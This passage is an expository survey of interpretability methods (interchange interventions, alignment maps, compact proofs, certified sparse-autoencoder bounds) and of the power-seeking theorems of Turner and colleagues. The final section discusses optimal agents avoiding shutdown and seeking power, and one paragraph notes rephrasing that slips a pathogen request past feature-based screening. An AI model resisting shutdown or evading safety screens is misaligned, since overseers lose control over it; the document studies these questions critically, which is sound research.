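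The definition doesn't restrict how parts of the network may correspond to parts of the algorithm. In 2025 other researchers proved that, without such a restriction, a network that solves a task passes the test for practically any algorithm that solves it. Their proof is consistent with the theorems of the original theory, so the dispute is over what passing the test proves.

### Swapping internal states

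Geiger and colleagues use a small example with four bits, x₁ to x₄. The algorithm computes B₁, which is 1 if x₁ = x₂ and 0 otherwise, and B₂, which does the same for x₃ and x₄. It answers "yes" if B₁ = B₂, which happens when both pairs match or neither does.

A simplified version of their network has four hidden units:

max(0, x₁ − x₂), max(0, x₂ − x₁), max(0, x₃ − x₄), max(0, x₄ − x₃)

The first two units are both 0 exactly when the first pair matches. The network outputs "yes" if their sum equals the sum of the last two units.

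Correct answers alone don't show that the network works like the algorithm, because other algorithms give the same answers. An interchange intervention tests the similarity more directly. Researchers use activation patching to replace an activation on one input, the base, with the activation from another, the source. They then make the same swap in the algorithm and compare the two outputs.

Suppose the base is (1, 1, 0, 1) and the source is (1, 0, 0, 0). On the base, B₁ is 1 and B₂ is 0, so the algorithm answers "no". On the source, B₁ is 0. Copying that value into the base makes B₁ and B₂ equal, and the algorithm's answer becomes "yes". In the network, copying the first two units from the source changes them from (0, 0) to (1, 0). Their sum is now 1, the same as for the last two units, so the network also answers "yes". The network and the algorithm agree for every other pair of inputs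 too, so the first two units correspond to B₁.

The test can also reject an algorithm. Suppose a rival algorithm stores a copy of x₁ and makes all the comparisons later, and someone proposes that the network's first two units hold this copy. With the source (0, 0, 0, 0), the swap sets the copy of x₁ to 0. The rival then compares 0 with 1 in both pairs, finds no match in either, and outputs "yes". But the first two units are (0, 0) for both inputs, so the swap doesn't change the network, which still outputs "no".

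### Alignment maps

Real networks rarely keep each variable in its own units. Suppose a layer stores two variables, a and b, as p = a + b and q = a − b. Swapping p alone would change both variables. Researchers therefore first apply an invertible function φ, called an alignment map, that rewrites the activation in new coordinates. Here φ would turn (p, q) into ((p + q)/2, (p − q)/2) = (a, b). They swap a and then apply the inverse, φ⁻¹, to return to the network's own coordinates.

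Distributed alignment search, a common method, trains φ by gradient descent so that the network's outputs after swaps match the algorithm's. It usually considers only rotations. The score, called interchange-intervention accuracy, is the share of swaps on held-out inputs after which the network gives the output the algorithm requires. With two possible answers, guessing scores about 50%.

### A map that matches everything

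Nothing in the definition requires φ to be a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if φ can be any invertible function, a suitable φ exists for any algorithm and any network that meet five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one after another, as texts and digital images can.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
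- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that produces it.
- The network has enough layers and units to give each of the algorithm's variables its own unit, in the right order, with a unit to spare in every layer.
- The network solves the task on ordinary inputs.

The small network above violates the second assumption. Its units take the same values whether the first pair is (0, 0) or (1, 1), so no map can recover x₁ from them, and the rival algorithm fails under every map. Larger networks may discard less. Sutter and colleagues proved that, ignoring rounding, transformers with random weights meet the second assumption with probability 1. The third assumption can fail in language models, since some can't produce every token in their vocabulary.

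The proof builds φ as a lookup table. Suppose a layer with two units has a different activation for each of 16 inputs, numbered 1 to 16, and φ sends the activation for input n to (n, n). To test the rival algorithm, we replace the first coordinate for the base input with the one for the source input. If the base is input n and the source is input m, the result is (m, n), which identifies both inputs, so we can work out the rival's output after the swap. We then choose an activation that no input produces and for which the network gives that same output, and define φ⁻¹ to send (m, n) there.

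There are 16 × 15 = 240 such points with m different from n. If m = n, the swap changes nothing, so the network's answer is right by the fifth assumption. The construction also works for an infinite list of inputs, because each output has a region of activations that produce it, and no list can include every activation in a region.

With this φ, the network passes every swap even if it computes nothing like the rival algorithm, because the table contains the algorithm. The network only has to keep its inputs distinct and be able to produce each answer. Sutter and colleagues accept that this is a form of extreme overfitting.

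Philosophers faced a similar problem decades ago. According to Geiger and colleagues, early accounts held that a physical system implements a computation if some mapping takes the system's states to the computation's states. "Triviality arguments" convinced many philosophers that this condition was too easy to satisfy. Geiger and colleagues also require the mapping to respect cause and effect, but the lookup table meets that requirement too.

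### Untrained models that pass

The theorem shows that a map exists but doesn't show that training would find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps, first on a larger version of the two-pair task, in which each item is a list of four numbers. Their network had three hidden layers of 16 units and answered more than 99% of ordinary inputs correctly. With linear maps, accuracy for the algorithm with two equality checks dropped substantially in the third layer. A researcher might take this drop as evidence about where the network stores the results of those checks. With a nonlinear map, which was a small invertible neural network, accuracy was near its maximum in all three layers. The most complex map also scored over 80% on a network with random weights.

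The rival that copies the first item stayed at around 50% with every kind of map. The nonlinear map fit 1,000 training examples with over 99% accuracy, but with 1.28 million examples it never passed 55%, even on the training data. Sutter and colleagues conclude that the map probably lacked the capacity for the complicated function in the proof.

The second experiment used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. Only the two largest models learned the task, but nonlinear maps reached 100% on *untrained* models of every size, using test sentences that were not in the training data.

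An untrained model can pass because the score measures only the model's answers after a swap. Applying φ and then φ⁻¹ without a swap changes nothing, so the map can't correct the model's ordinary answers. But a swap creates a new activation, and the map determines what that activation is. These models violate the theorem's fifth assumption, so the experiment goes beyond what the theorem covers. An easy safeguard would be to report the model's ordinary accuracy next to the score, which would expose an untrained model but not a trained one that solves the task with a different algorithm.

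Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment on five more versions of the largest model, each trained from a different random start. They found perfect alignments in most cases, but they could not align one version, and another never learned the task.

### Are linear maps safe?

The lookup table is far from linear, so restricting φ to linear maps blocks the proof. But using only linear maps also means assuming that networks encode variables linearly, as directions in the space of activations, which is part of what researchers want to find out. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that networks don't always do this, including language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix. They advise using linear maps when there is reason to expect the network to encode the variables in question linearly.

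Even then, a swap can succeed for the wrong reason. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, give a worked example based on the illusion that Makelov, Lange, Geiger and Nanda described in 2024. A layer has three coordinates, and the output is the sum of the second and third. Two inputs give these activations:

A: (2, 0, 1), with output 1

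B: (0, 0, 0), with output 0

The network distinguishes A from B by the third coordinate. The output ignores the first coordinate, and the second is 0 for both inputs. Suppose a researcher patches B with A's component along the direction (1, 1, 0). The difference between A and B along that direction is (1, 1, 0), so B becomes (1, 1, 0) and its output rises to 1, the same as for A. The third coordinate, which the network normally uses to tell the inputs apart, is still 0. The patch has copied a difference in the first coordinate, which the output ignores, into the second, which is normally inactive. This needs no unusual map, since a rotation can line up one of its axes with (1, 1, 0).

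Patching each coordinate separately reveals the mistake. Changing the first or second coordinate alone leaves the output at 0, while changing the third alone raises it to 1.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied to the 2024 paper that a patch isn't always misleading when it uses a direction that the output ignores. A network might store a variable along a direction that partly overlaps with ignored ones. If the first two coordinates in the example normally rose and fell together, (1, 1, 0) could be such a direction. Here the second coordinate stays at 0, so the reply doesn't justify this patch, but researchers do have to check each case. Geiger, a leading author of the theory, co-wrote both the warning and the reply.

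Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, describe a broader version of the problem in which both directions may be in normal use. They imagine someone testing the absurd hypothesis that a language model uses a singular verb after "the man" and a plural verb after "the woman". Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first, g, is −1 for a man and 1 for a woman, and doesn't affect the verb. The second, n, makes the verb plural when it is positive and is −1 for both sentences. Consider the linear map

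φ(g, n) = (g, n − g), with inverse φ⁻¹(u, w) = (u, w + u)

For "the man", φ gives (−1, 0). Replacing the first coordinate with the 1 from "the woman" gives (1, 0), which φ⁻¹ maps to (1, 1). Since n is now positive, the verb becomes plural. In the other direction, "the woman" gives (1, −2), the swap gives (−1, −2), and φ⁻¹ returns (−1, −3), so the verb stays singular. The model has no link from gender to number, and the verb changes in the first case only because φ⁻¹ adds u to w.

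Sutter, Yao and colleagues state a theorem that a linear map of this kind exists whenever one direction separates the inputs cleanly enough and another controls the output. They also give a version for rotations, under stricter conditions. The theorem for linear maps needs one more condition, which the 2025 theorem assumed, that the network already gives the algorithm's answers when nobody intervenes. Without it, if base and source are the same sentence about a woman, the swap changes nothing and the verb stays singular, although the hypothesis requires a plural.

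Their second case meets that condition. Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy, and one hypothesis, from a public benchmark of interpretability methods, was that it might do so with a "carry the one" variable. A successful swap would remove the carry and change the answer to 27 + 64 from 91 to 81. Rotations could not align this variable with the model. Adding a linear map of just two coordinates after the rotation made the swaps work on held-out problems.

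Two checks suggest that the match is spurious. First, Sutter, Yao and colleagues moved activations within these two dimensions. One direction separated problems with and without a carry, while a perpendicular direction changed the answer by 10. For subject-verb agreement, which the model does compute, a single direction could both separate the cases and change the output. Second, they removed the two dimensions from the model, and its accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.12% ± 0.13 points. The drop is slightly larger than for random pairs but far too small for a variable that addition depends on, unless the rest of the model compensates, which the researchers acknowledge language models can sometimes do.

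### New inputs and simpler maps

Another reply is to require that the map work on new inputs. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because the lookup table has an entry for every possible input, while a map trained on limited data has to extrapolate. In the Pythia experiments, maps for the untrained models worked on new sentences that reused the training names. When the test sentences contained only new names, none of the maps Sutter, Minder and colleagues trained worked on an untrained model. On the same test, the nonlinear map for the fully trained model with 410 million parameters still scored 100%, and the linear map did reasonably well. The paper's main text mentions only the failure, but the contrast in the appendix is good evidence for this reply.

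Geiger and colleagues accept that loose limits on the mapping could justify too many claims about what a system represents. They too argue that generalization and prediction are the most promising way to study the problem. But generalization is not sufficient, because the spurious match for carrying also worked on held-out additions.

A third option is to treat the map's complexity as part of the claim. The lookup table needs an entry for every pair of different inputs, so a million inputs need about a trillion entries, and any reasonable size limit would exclude it. But much smaller maps also matched untrained models. For the largest Pythia model, an eight-layer map was near-perfect throughout training, even before the model began to learn the task around step 3,000. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only as training went on, and the score of linear maps roughly followed the model's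 performance.

A map's complexity is therefore informative, but there is no principle for deciding how much accuracy should justify how much complexity. Researchers had the same debate about probes (small models trained to read a concept from activations) and never settled it, as Sutter, Minder and colleagues note. A researcher can avoid choosing a cut-off by reporting the score for maps of several sizes, on both the trained model and an untrained copy that serves as a null baseline.

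Another way to restrict a linear map is to limit how much it can stretch activations. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), which compares explanations of different models, uses linear maps that can't lengthen any vector. If φ and φ⁻¹ both had to meet this limit, only rotations and reflections would be allowed. That would exclude the gender map above, but not the patch along (1, 1, 0).

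### What the swaps can identify

Recent work on causal inference separates questions that a single score combines. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that exact agreement under interventions does not determine where the network represents each variable. The stricter definition, constructive abstraction, assigns each variable its own separate part of the network. The lookup table satisfies even this definition after φ has rewritten the activations. But the variable's location means little, because every coordinate contains the whole input and another table could have put the variable in any of them.

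In *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) want papers to state which interventions they used and which explanations those interventions can't tell apart, a set they call an equivalence class. By the 2025 theorem, the class for an unrestricted φ contains every algorithm that solves the task and fits into the network, so a perfect score is no reason to prefer any one of them. Restricting φ makes the class smaller, but only if the restriction is true of the network. A paper should therefore disclose the restriction as an assumption, like those that Lin and Liu looked for in their audit.

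Joshi and colleagues illustrate the limits with a model that refuses harmful requests. If changing an activation makes the model refuse, researchers can conclude that the change causes refusal under the conditions they tested, but not that they have found *the* refusal mechanism or that the change will work against new attempts to get round the model's safeguards. Similarly, the swaps in Llama show that moving an activation in a certain direction changes a sum by 10. To show that the model carries the one in this way, researchers would also need evidence from its normal operation, such as a clear loss of accuracy when they remove that direction.

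## Networks that learn group operations: turning an explanation into a proof

Interventions also failed to settle a dispute about much smaller networks, which learn to combine reorderings of a few objects. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) concluded that these networks multiply matrices. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained the same kind of network on the same task and concluded that it sorts the reorderings into sets called cosets. Both teams thought they had fully worked out the algorithm. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) later found structure that both had missed, and tested their own explanation by turning it into a proof about the network's accuracy.

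### Combining reorderings

A group is a set with a rule for combining any two elements into a third. The rule is associative, one element leaves every element it is combined with unchanged, and every element has an inverse that undoes it. The reorderings of a few objects form a group, in which combining x and y means doing y and then x. Five objects have 120 reorderings, so there are 14,400 ordered pairs to combine.

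The network receives x and y only as labels and gives a score to each of the 120 possible answers, z. Each unit in its single hidden layer has one number for every possible x and one for every possible y. The unit adds the two numbers for its input and replaces a negative sum with zero, an operation called ReLU. The result then raises or lowers the scores:

score(z) = bias(z) + Σᵢ uᵢ(z) · max(0, lᵢ(x) + rᵢ(y))

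The dispute is about which numbers training puts into l, r and u, and why they work.

Reordering three objects is enough to illustrate both explanations. There are six reorderings: one changes nothing, three swap two objects, and two move all three objects in a cycle. If the objects sit at the corners of an equilateral triangle centred on the origin, the swaps are reflections and the cycles are rotations by 120 degrees. Each reordering then has a 2×2 matrix, and multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined reordering. Assigning matrices to group elements in this way is called a representation, written ρ.

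According to Chughtai and colleagues, the network converts x and y into matrices ρ(x) and ρ(y), multiplies them, and scores each answer z by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(x)ρ(y)ρ(z)⁻¹. For the right answer, this product is the identity matrix, whose trace is 2. For a wrong answer, it is a reflection, with trace 0, or a rotation, with trace −1, so the right answer always gets the highest score.

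The coset explanation starts from a subgroup, a smaller group inside the group. For example, the two reorderings that keep corner 1 in place, changing nothing and swapping corners 2 and 3, form a subgroup. Combining a fixed reordering with each member of a subgroup gives a coset. If the subgroup member acts first, the reorderings in this example split into three cosets of two, according to where they send corner 1. If it acts second, they split according to which corner they send to corner 1.

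Stander and colleagues proposed that the network uses cosets to rule out answers. For example, it can test whether the combined reordering sends corner 1 to corner 2. If y sends corner 1 to corner k, then x must send k to corner 2. With the three corners labelled 1, 0 and −1, one hidden unit subtracts the label of the corner to which y sends corner 1 from the label of the corner that x sends to corner 2. The difference is zero exactly when the two corners match. Because ReLU removes negative results, another unit computes the same difference with the opposite sign. If either unit is active, the combined reordering doesn't send corner 1 to corner 2, and the network lowers the scores of the two answers that do. Nine such tests single out the answer for three objects, and 25 do so for five.

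### Evidence that fits both explanations

Chughtai and colleagues studied one network trained to combine reorderings of five objects. The network used two representations, one with 4×4 matrices and one that assigns 1 or −1 to each reordering. The traces of these two representations explained 84.8% of the variation in the network's scores. The network's input vectors occupied only 17 of 120 dimensions, one for each of the 16 matrix entries and one for the sign. When they removed the part of the hidden activations that matched the 4×4 product matrix, the network's loss rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is higher than the 4.79 it would get by giving every answer the same score.

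Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks to combine reorderings of five objects and 100 to do the same with six. In more than 99.2% of hidden units, grouping the reorderings by the cosets of some subgroup reduced the variation in the unit's values, usually to almost zero. Removing the other units left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 networks. Apart from the sign of a reordering, they found no evidence that the networks stored matrices or multiplied them.

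They also showed why the scores look like traces. In the triangle example, the number of corners that the right answer and a candidate answer send to the same place is 3 if the candidate is right, 1 if the two differ by a swap, and 0 if they differ by a rotation. The corresponding traces are 2, 0 and −1, each one less than the count. A network that counts shared cosets therefore produces the same pattern of scores as one that computes traces, so we can't tell from the scores which one it is.

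Stander and colleagues hoped to settle the question with interventions, and the networks reacted as the coset explanation predicts. Wu and colleagues then repeated the interventions on networks trained to add numbers modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, the only subgroups are the whole group and the one containing just 0, so these networks can't use the coset algorithm.

| Change to the network | Accuracy, five objects | Accuracy, addition modulo 53 |
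|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the numbers for x and y | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of the numbers for x only | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse both signs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Use the absolute value instead of ReLU | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise with an average of 1 | 88% | 49.8% |
| Add noise with an average of −1 | 98% | 83.2% |

The two columns follow the same pattern, so passing these tests is weak evidence that a network uses cosets. Stander and colleagues were especially impressed that replacing ReLU with the absolute value reduced the loss, which they thought the matrix explanation didn't predict. The same change also reduced the loss modulo 53, from 0.071 to 0.0045. Wu and colleagues explain this by writing ReLU(t) as t/2 + |t|/2. The t/2 terms cancel out across the units, so switching to |t| roughly doubles the scores, which makes an accurate network more confident.

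*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes networks for modular addition in terms of "approximate cosets", sets that behave much like cosets even where exact ones don't exist. If networks that add modulo 53 use something similar, it is less surprising that they react to the interventions in the same way. But the interventions would then support a looser idea than the exact cosets that Stander and colleagues proposed.

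### Corners that only change places

Wu and colleagues found that the numbers in the hidden units come from a geometric shape. Every matrix of the representation moves the triangle's corners onto corners. Wu and colleagues use the term ρ-set for any set of vectors that the matrices only rearrange in this way. For five objects, the simplest useful ρ-set is five evenly spaced points in four dimensions.

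A unit's numbers are the positions of these points along some direction, a. With a suitable direction and scale, the corners of the triangle have positions 1, 0 and −1, which are the labels in the coset example. A position depends only on the corner, so the numbers are constant on cosets. They are also weighted sums of the entries of ρ(x), as Chughtai and colleagues observed. Wu and colleagues proved that numbers with both properties must come from a ρ-set in this way. The two earlier papers therefore each described a real property of the same units.

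Neither had explained how the units work together. Chughtai and colleagues didn't work out how ReLU units multiply matrices, and Stander and colleagues left open which labels the network uses and how it turns active units into scores. In the explanation by Wu and colleagues, there is one unit for every ordered pair of corners, b and b′, and all units share the same direction:

score(z) = −Σ (b · ρ(z)b′) × max(0, a · ρ(x)⁻¹b − a · ρ(y)b′)

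Real networks sometimes split the work of one pair among several units. The group of permutations of five objects has two representations with 4×4 matrices, and Chughtai and colleagues were puzzled that networks learned one far more often than the other. This explanation accounts for the difference by the number of units each requires. The smallest ρ-set of the more frequently learned representation has five points, so the sum needs 5² = 25 units, while the other's has ten points and needs 100. A six-dimensional representation would need 400 units, more than the 128 in the main network, and none of 50 networks learned it.

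### From an explanation to a guarantee

Wu and colleagues took their test from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024). The idea is that people who understand a network should be able to guarantee its accuracy with less computation than it takes to try every input. They write a program that takes the network's weights and the explanation and returns a lower bound on the network's accuracy. The program can't assume that the explanation is true, so a false explanation can lower the bound but can't raise it above the true accuracy. A record of the program's calculations, together with an argument that the program is sound, proves the bound for that particular network.

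The triangle shows how this works. In the formula above, the score of z depends only on x⁻¹zy⁻¹, the reordering that remains after undoing x and y. With corners of length 1 at positions 1, 0 and −1, the formula gives these scores:

- The right answer gets 2.
- Two wrong answers get ½.
- The other three wrong answers get −1.

Every input produces the same six scores, assigned to different answers. Checking one input therefore proves that this ideal network is right on all 36 inputs.

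A trained network will differ slightly from the ideal one. Suppose the program compares their weights and proves that no score differs by more than 0.7. The right answer then scores at least 1.3 and every wrong answer at most 1.2, so the trained network's guaranteed accuracy is 100%. If the program can only prove a limit of 0.8, the right answer might score as low as 1.2 and a wrong one as high as 1.3. The guaranteed accuracy is then 0%, even if the trained network never makes a mistake.

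*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) proposes criteria for judging explanations in interpretability, and it values the method for measuring accuracy and simplicity together. An explanation that just listed every weight would be accurate but would save no computation.

### Guarantees for half of the networks

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks to compose permutations of five objects. Trying all 14,400 inputs took an average of 2.20 seconds per network and confirmed an average accuracy of 100%, to the nearest percent. The program based on ρ-sets took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed an accuracy of 50.4% on average. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks and gave no guarantee for roughly half.

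The explanation fitted 55 of the networks, whose average guarantee was 91.7%. Those 55 account for the whole overall average, so the other 45 had guarantees of practically zero. In some of the 45, the direction a varied between units, and in others some pairs of corners were missing. Wu and colleagues found many of these differences by looking into why the proofs had failed, which is a good argument for the method. The numbers in all 100 networks still showed both of the earlier patterns, so the fuller explanation covers fewer networks than the observations it unites. The explanation did worse on another group, the 60 reorderings of five objects that consist of an even number of swaps, where 78% of the networks didn't fit.

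The program based on cosets could not guarantee more than 0% accuracy for any network. This doesn't refute the coset explanation, which correctly describes the individual units. The program had to assume the worst case wherever the explanation left something unspecified, and Wu and colleagues, who wrote the program, concede that some of their assumptions may have been more pessimistic than necessary. They also report that they got no useful guarantee from the matrix explanation, but they give measurements only for cosets.

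The proof saves less time than it seems to, because the 0.75 seconds don't include finding the explanation. Wu and colleagues automated that search, ran it several times for each network and kept the result with the best guarantee. In theory, the proof's advantage grows with the size of the group. For a fixed number of units, the computation needed to try every input is proportional to the cube of the group's size, while the computation needed for the ρ-set proof is proportional to its square.

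Later theory supports part of the ρ-set explanation. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied simplified networks that square each sum instead of applying ReLU, trained on every pair. It proved that each unit almost surely settles on a single representation that can't be split into smaller ones. A unit's input and output numbers also line up in a way that Wu and colleagues had observed in trained ReLU networks. But the theorem doesn't show that the vectors lie on a ρ-set, so it doesn't explain the cosets. In November 2026, *Can small transformers learn the language of Coxeter groups?* still cited the original dispute as a reminder that experts disagree about what a model has learned.

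### Cheaper proofs, weaker guarantees

Gross and colleagues had developed the method on a different task. They trained 151 small transformers to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. The networks give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, and then copy the numbers they attend to. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies, which used this explanation to different degrees. Four of them show the trade-off:

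| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try all 16.8 million inputs | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also treat groups of small numbers together | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also approximate the attention and direct-path matrices | 2 million | 28.3% |

The second proof works because attention produces a weighted average. An input with four different numbers gives a mixture of the results for simpler inputs, so if the network is right on all the relevant simpler inputs, it is right on the mixture too. This reduces the computation by a factor of about four million and lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points. The proofs that need less computation rely on more of the explanation, and their guarantees are weaker because the explanation is only approximately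 true.

A guarantee can also be weak because the proof is crude. Without one technical trick, the guarantee in the third row falls from 70.2% to 34.9%, for the same network and about the same number of operations. The trick deals with a sum of two terms that depend on the same number. Finding the worst case of each term separately may give that number two different values at once, which no real input can do.

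Small errors are a more serious obstacle, because a proof has to assume that they combine in the worst possible way. The networks' attention calculation multiplies four matrices, each with one dominant pattern and a little noise. When Gross and colleagues approximated each matrix separately, their proven limit on the total error was orders of magnitude above the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that the way noise cancels out in a network often has no short explanation. They suggest, as one option, replacing worst-case proofs with estimates of what typically happens.

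More layers make this worse. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), which tries to build such proofs automatically, uses a limit of the form

error after a layer ≤ K × error before it + new error

where K is the most by which the layer can magnify a difference. If K is 2 and each layer adds an error of 0.01, the limit after 12 layers is 0.01 × (2¹² − 1), or about 41. The actual error may still be tiny.

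The paper builds its proofs from crosscoders, sparse autoencoders that cover several layers at once, to avoid writing a new proof for each model. On a 33-million-parameter language model that writes children's stories, the method gave useful bounds within single layers but no useful bounds for the whole model.

### Certified limits for language models

Because proofs about whole language models are infeasible, researchers seek narrower guarantees. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies that attention mechanisms in GPT-2, a 2019 language model, persist when the input changes slightly. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) study the sparse networks that researchers interpret in place of the original model. Some are sparse autoencoders, and others are transcoders, which reproduce the output of a layer component from its input.

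Ladner and Althoff first showed how easily the readings change by replacing a single word with a synonym and comparing the 20 most active features before and after. For GPT-2's autoencoders, the overlap in the worst layer was 0.27, or about eight or nine shared features. When a language model rephrased the whole sentence, the overlap fell to 0.05, or about two features. In one example, the features for a sentence about culturing a pathogen changed to features about workplace culture, so someone screening for dangerous requests would have let it through. Some changes may be legitimate, since a dictionary synonym doesn't always mean the same thing in context.

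They then measured how much a stand-in can differ from the model. For each layer, they took the activations for a sentence and its variants and considered the whole region between them. A verification program calculated an upper bound on the largest difference in any coordinate within that region, and a search for bad cases gave a lower bound. Comparing the two helps to show whether a high upper bound comes from a poor stand-in or an imprecise proof. In later layers of GPT-2, both bounds rose, so the growing difference between the stand-in and the model was not just an artefact of the proof.

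Ladner and Althoff also retrained the autoencoder for layer 6 with a penalty on the differences the verifier must allow for. This cut the certified ceiling by about 90% and the average number of active features by 81%, to 13.9. But they could prove only that at least two or three of the original top 20 features would stay in the top 20 across the region, though more may do so in practice. They attribute much of the instability to GPT-2 itself, which changed its prediction of the next token for 21% of the single-word replacements.

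The guarantees for separate layers don't yet combine into a guarantee for the whole model. That would require every activation one block could produce to lie inside the region certified for the next, and at layer 6 the certified region is about five times too small. Lean has checked the proofs, but a stand-in with a small certified error can still lack a feature for something dangerous that the model represents.

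## Power-seeking theorems: from optimal policies to trained systems

Some theorems in AI safety predict how future systems will behave. Turner, Smith and colleagues proved the best-known ones in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019; published at NeurIPS in 2021). They showed that in many simple environments, most goals give an agent a reason to keep its options open, for example by avoiding shutdown. The main dispute is over whether we can learn anything from the theorems about the AI systems people actually train, rather than over the proofs. Turner, the lead author, now thinks we can learn very little from the original theorems.

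Steve Omohundro in 2008 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012 had already argued that survival and resources help with almost any goal, so intelligent agents with very different goals would pursue them. Bostrom called this the instrumental convergence thesis. Sceptics such as the AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that its proponents were projecting human drives onto machines. Turner and colleagues wanted to show that the tendency could come from the structure of the environment rather than from human-like drives.

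### Two doors

They modelled the agent's situation as a Markov decision process. This consists of a finite set of states, a set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and action. A reward function assigns a number to every state, and a policy assigns an action to every state. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected value of

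R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

where s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on are the states the agent passes through. The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1, and a patient agent has a γ close to 1.

Suppose an agent faces two doors. The first leads to A, and the second leads to a room with exits to B and C. Once the agent reaches A, B or C, it stays there forever. A patient agent hardly cares about the one step it spends in the room, so it heads for whichever of A, B and C has the highest reward. If the rewards are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, each of the three has a 1/3 chance of being the highest, so the second door is optimal with probability 2/3. An agent with a discount factor γ near 0 cares only about the next step, so it compares A with the room, and each door is optimal half of the time.

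The published theorems use permutations instead of random draws. Suppose A has a reward of 5, B of 1 and C of 0. There are six ways to assign these numbers to the three places. The first door is optimal in the two cases where A gets the 5, and the second door is optimal in the other four. Turner and colleagues count an action as better for "most" reward functions if, whatever the starting numbers, it is better in at least half of the permutations for which the two actions differ.

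The theorem is about all six reward functions as a group. It doesn't contradict the fact that the first door is optimal for the one we started with.

### Power as average success

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible goals:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the highest expected sum of rewards available from state s, and E averages over reward functions. The formula subtracts the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer influence, and rescales the rest. For a patient agent and rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, A has a power of 1/2. The room has a power of 2/3, which is the expected value of the higher of two such rewards. The second door therefore leads to more power and is also optimal more often.

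The main theorem extends this to larger environments by comparing the long-run outcomes that a patient agent can reach after each of two actions. If the two sets of outcomes don't overlap and one contains a copy of the other, most reward functions favour the action that leads to the larger set. Being switched off is a single outcome. If an agent that stays on can choose among 99 others, shutdown is best for only 1% of permutations. In Pac-Man, most reward functions likewise make it optimal not to die immediately, even if they are unrelated to the game's score.

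### A misread theorem

The first version of the paper, from December 2019, drew much stronger conclusions. Its last theorem split a state's power into contributions from different groups of paths. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a group that contributes 100 times as much power as another is at least 50 times as likely to contain the optimal path. The paper concluded that patient optimal agents will usually acquire resources and resist being switched off. It also said the theorem implied that the optimal policies of most such agents in the real world are "malign".

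Rohin Shah, who later co-authored the paper, and Vanessa Kosoy soon noticed that the theorem did not support this reading. A group's contribution to power already includes the probability that one of its paths is optimal, so one must know how often those paths are optimal before concluding that the contribution is large. But how often they are optimal is what the theorem was supposed to establish. In *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, Turner called the relationship "a bit tautological" and softened the claims.

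Shah also suggested an example in which the choice with more power is optimal less often. A student can go to college, which leads to two careers, or to a trade school, which leads to a third career and still allows college afterwards. The trade school leaves all three careers open, so it has a power of 3/4, against 2/3 for college. But if each career is equally likely to be the best, two thirds of students should go straight to college. The published paper includes a counterexample with the same figures. The main theorem doesn't apply because both choices allow the college careers, so their outcomes overlap.

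Turner wrote at the time that none of the proofs were known to be wrong. Turner's later accounts of the revisions mention the misreading, added disclaimers, and more general theorems that no longer need independent rewards, but no faulty proof. The correction therefore concerned what was inferred from the theorems. The final paper cautions that its results "do not mathematically *prove* that hypothetical superintelligent AI agents will seek power". People who warn about AI risk have nonetheless cited the theorems as formal support for expecting advanced systems to seek power.

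### What the small models leave out

Trained systems are rarely optimal, and an agent's limits can reverse the prediction. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues describe a choice between left and right. Going left gives easy access to two final states. Going right gives access to three, but two of them each require one particular action out of an enormous number. An optimal agent has more power on the right, but an agent that learns by trial and error will almost certainly never find those two actions, so it has more power on the left.

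Developers don't pick reward functions at random, either. They might reward a system for accepting shutdown, and the theorem doesn't establish whether their reward function is one of the exceptions. The first version of the paper anticipated this objection. Its stated concern was that a typical reward function leads to bad behaviour, so developers need a specific reason to trust the one they chose. This is a reasonable argument for placing the burden of proof on developers, but it doesn't give the probability that a carefully chosen reward function fails.

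The number of outcomes also depends on how the modeller describes the world. Suppose A is a hall with three seats, and the modeller lists each seat as a separate outcome. Three of the five outcomes are now behind the first door, so that door is optimal for 3/5 of the permutations instead of 1/3, even though the building is the same. The new model treats the difference between two seats as no less important, on average, than the difference between A and B. For a real system, someone has to decide which differences count before applying the theorem.

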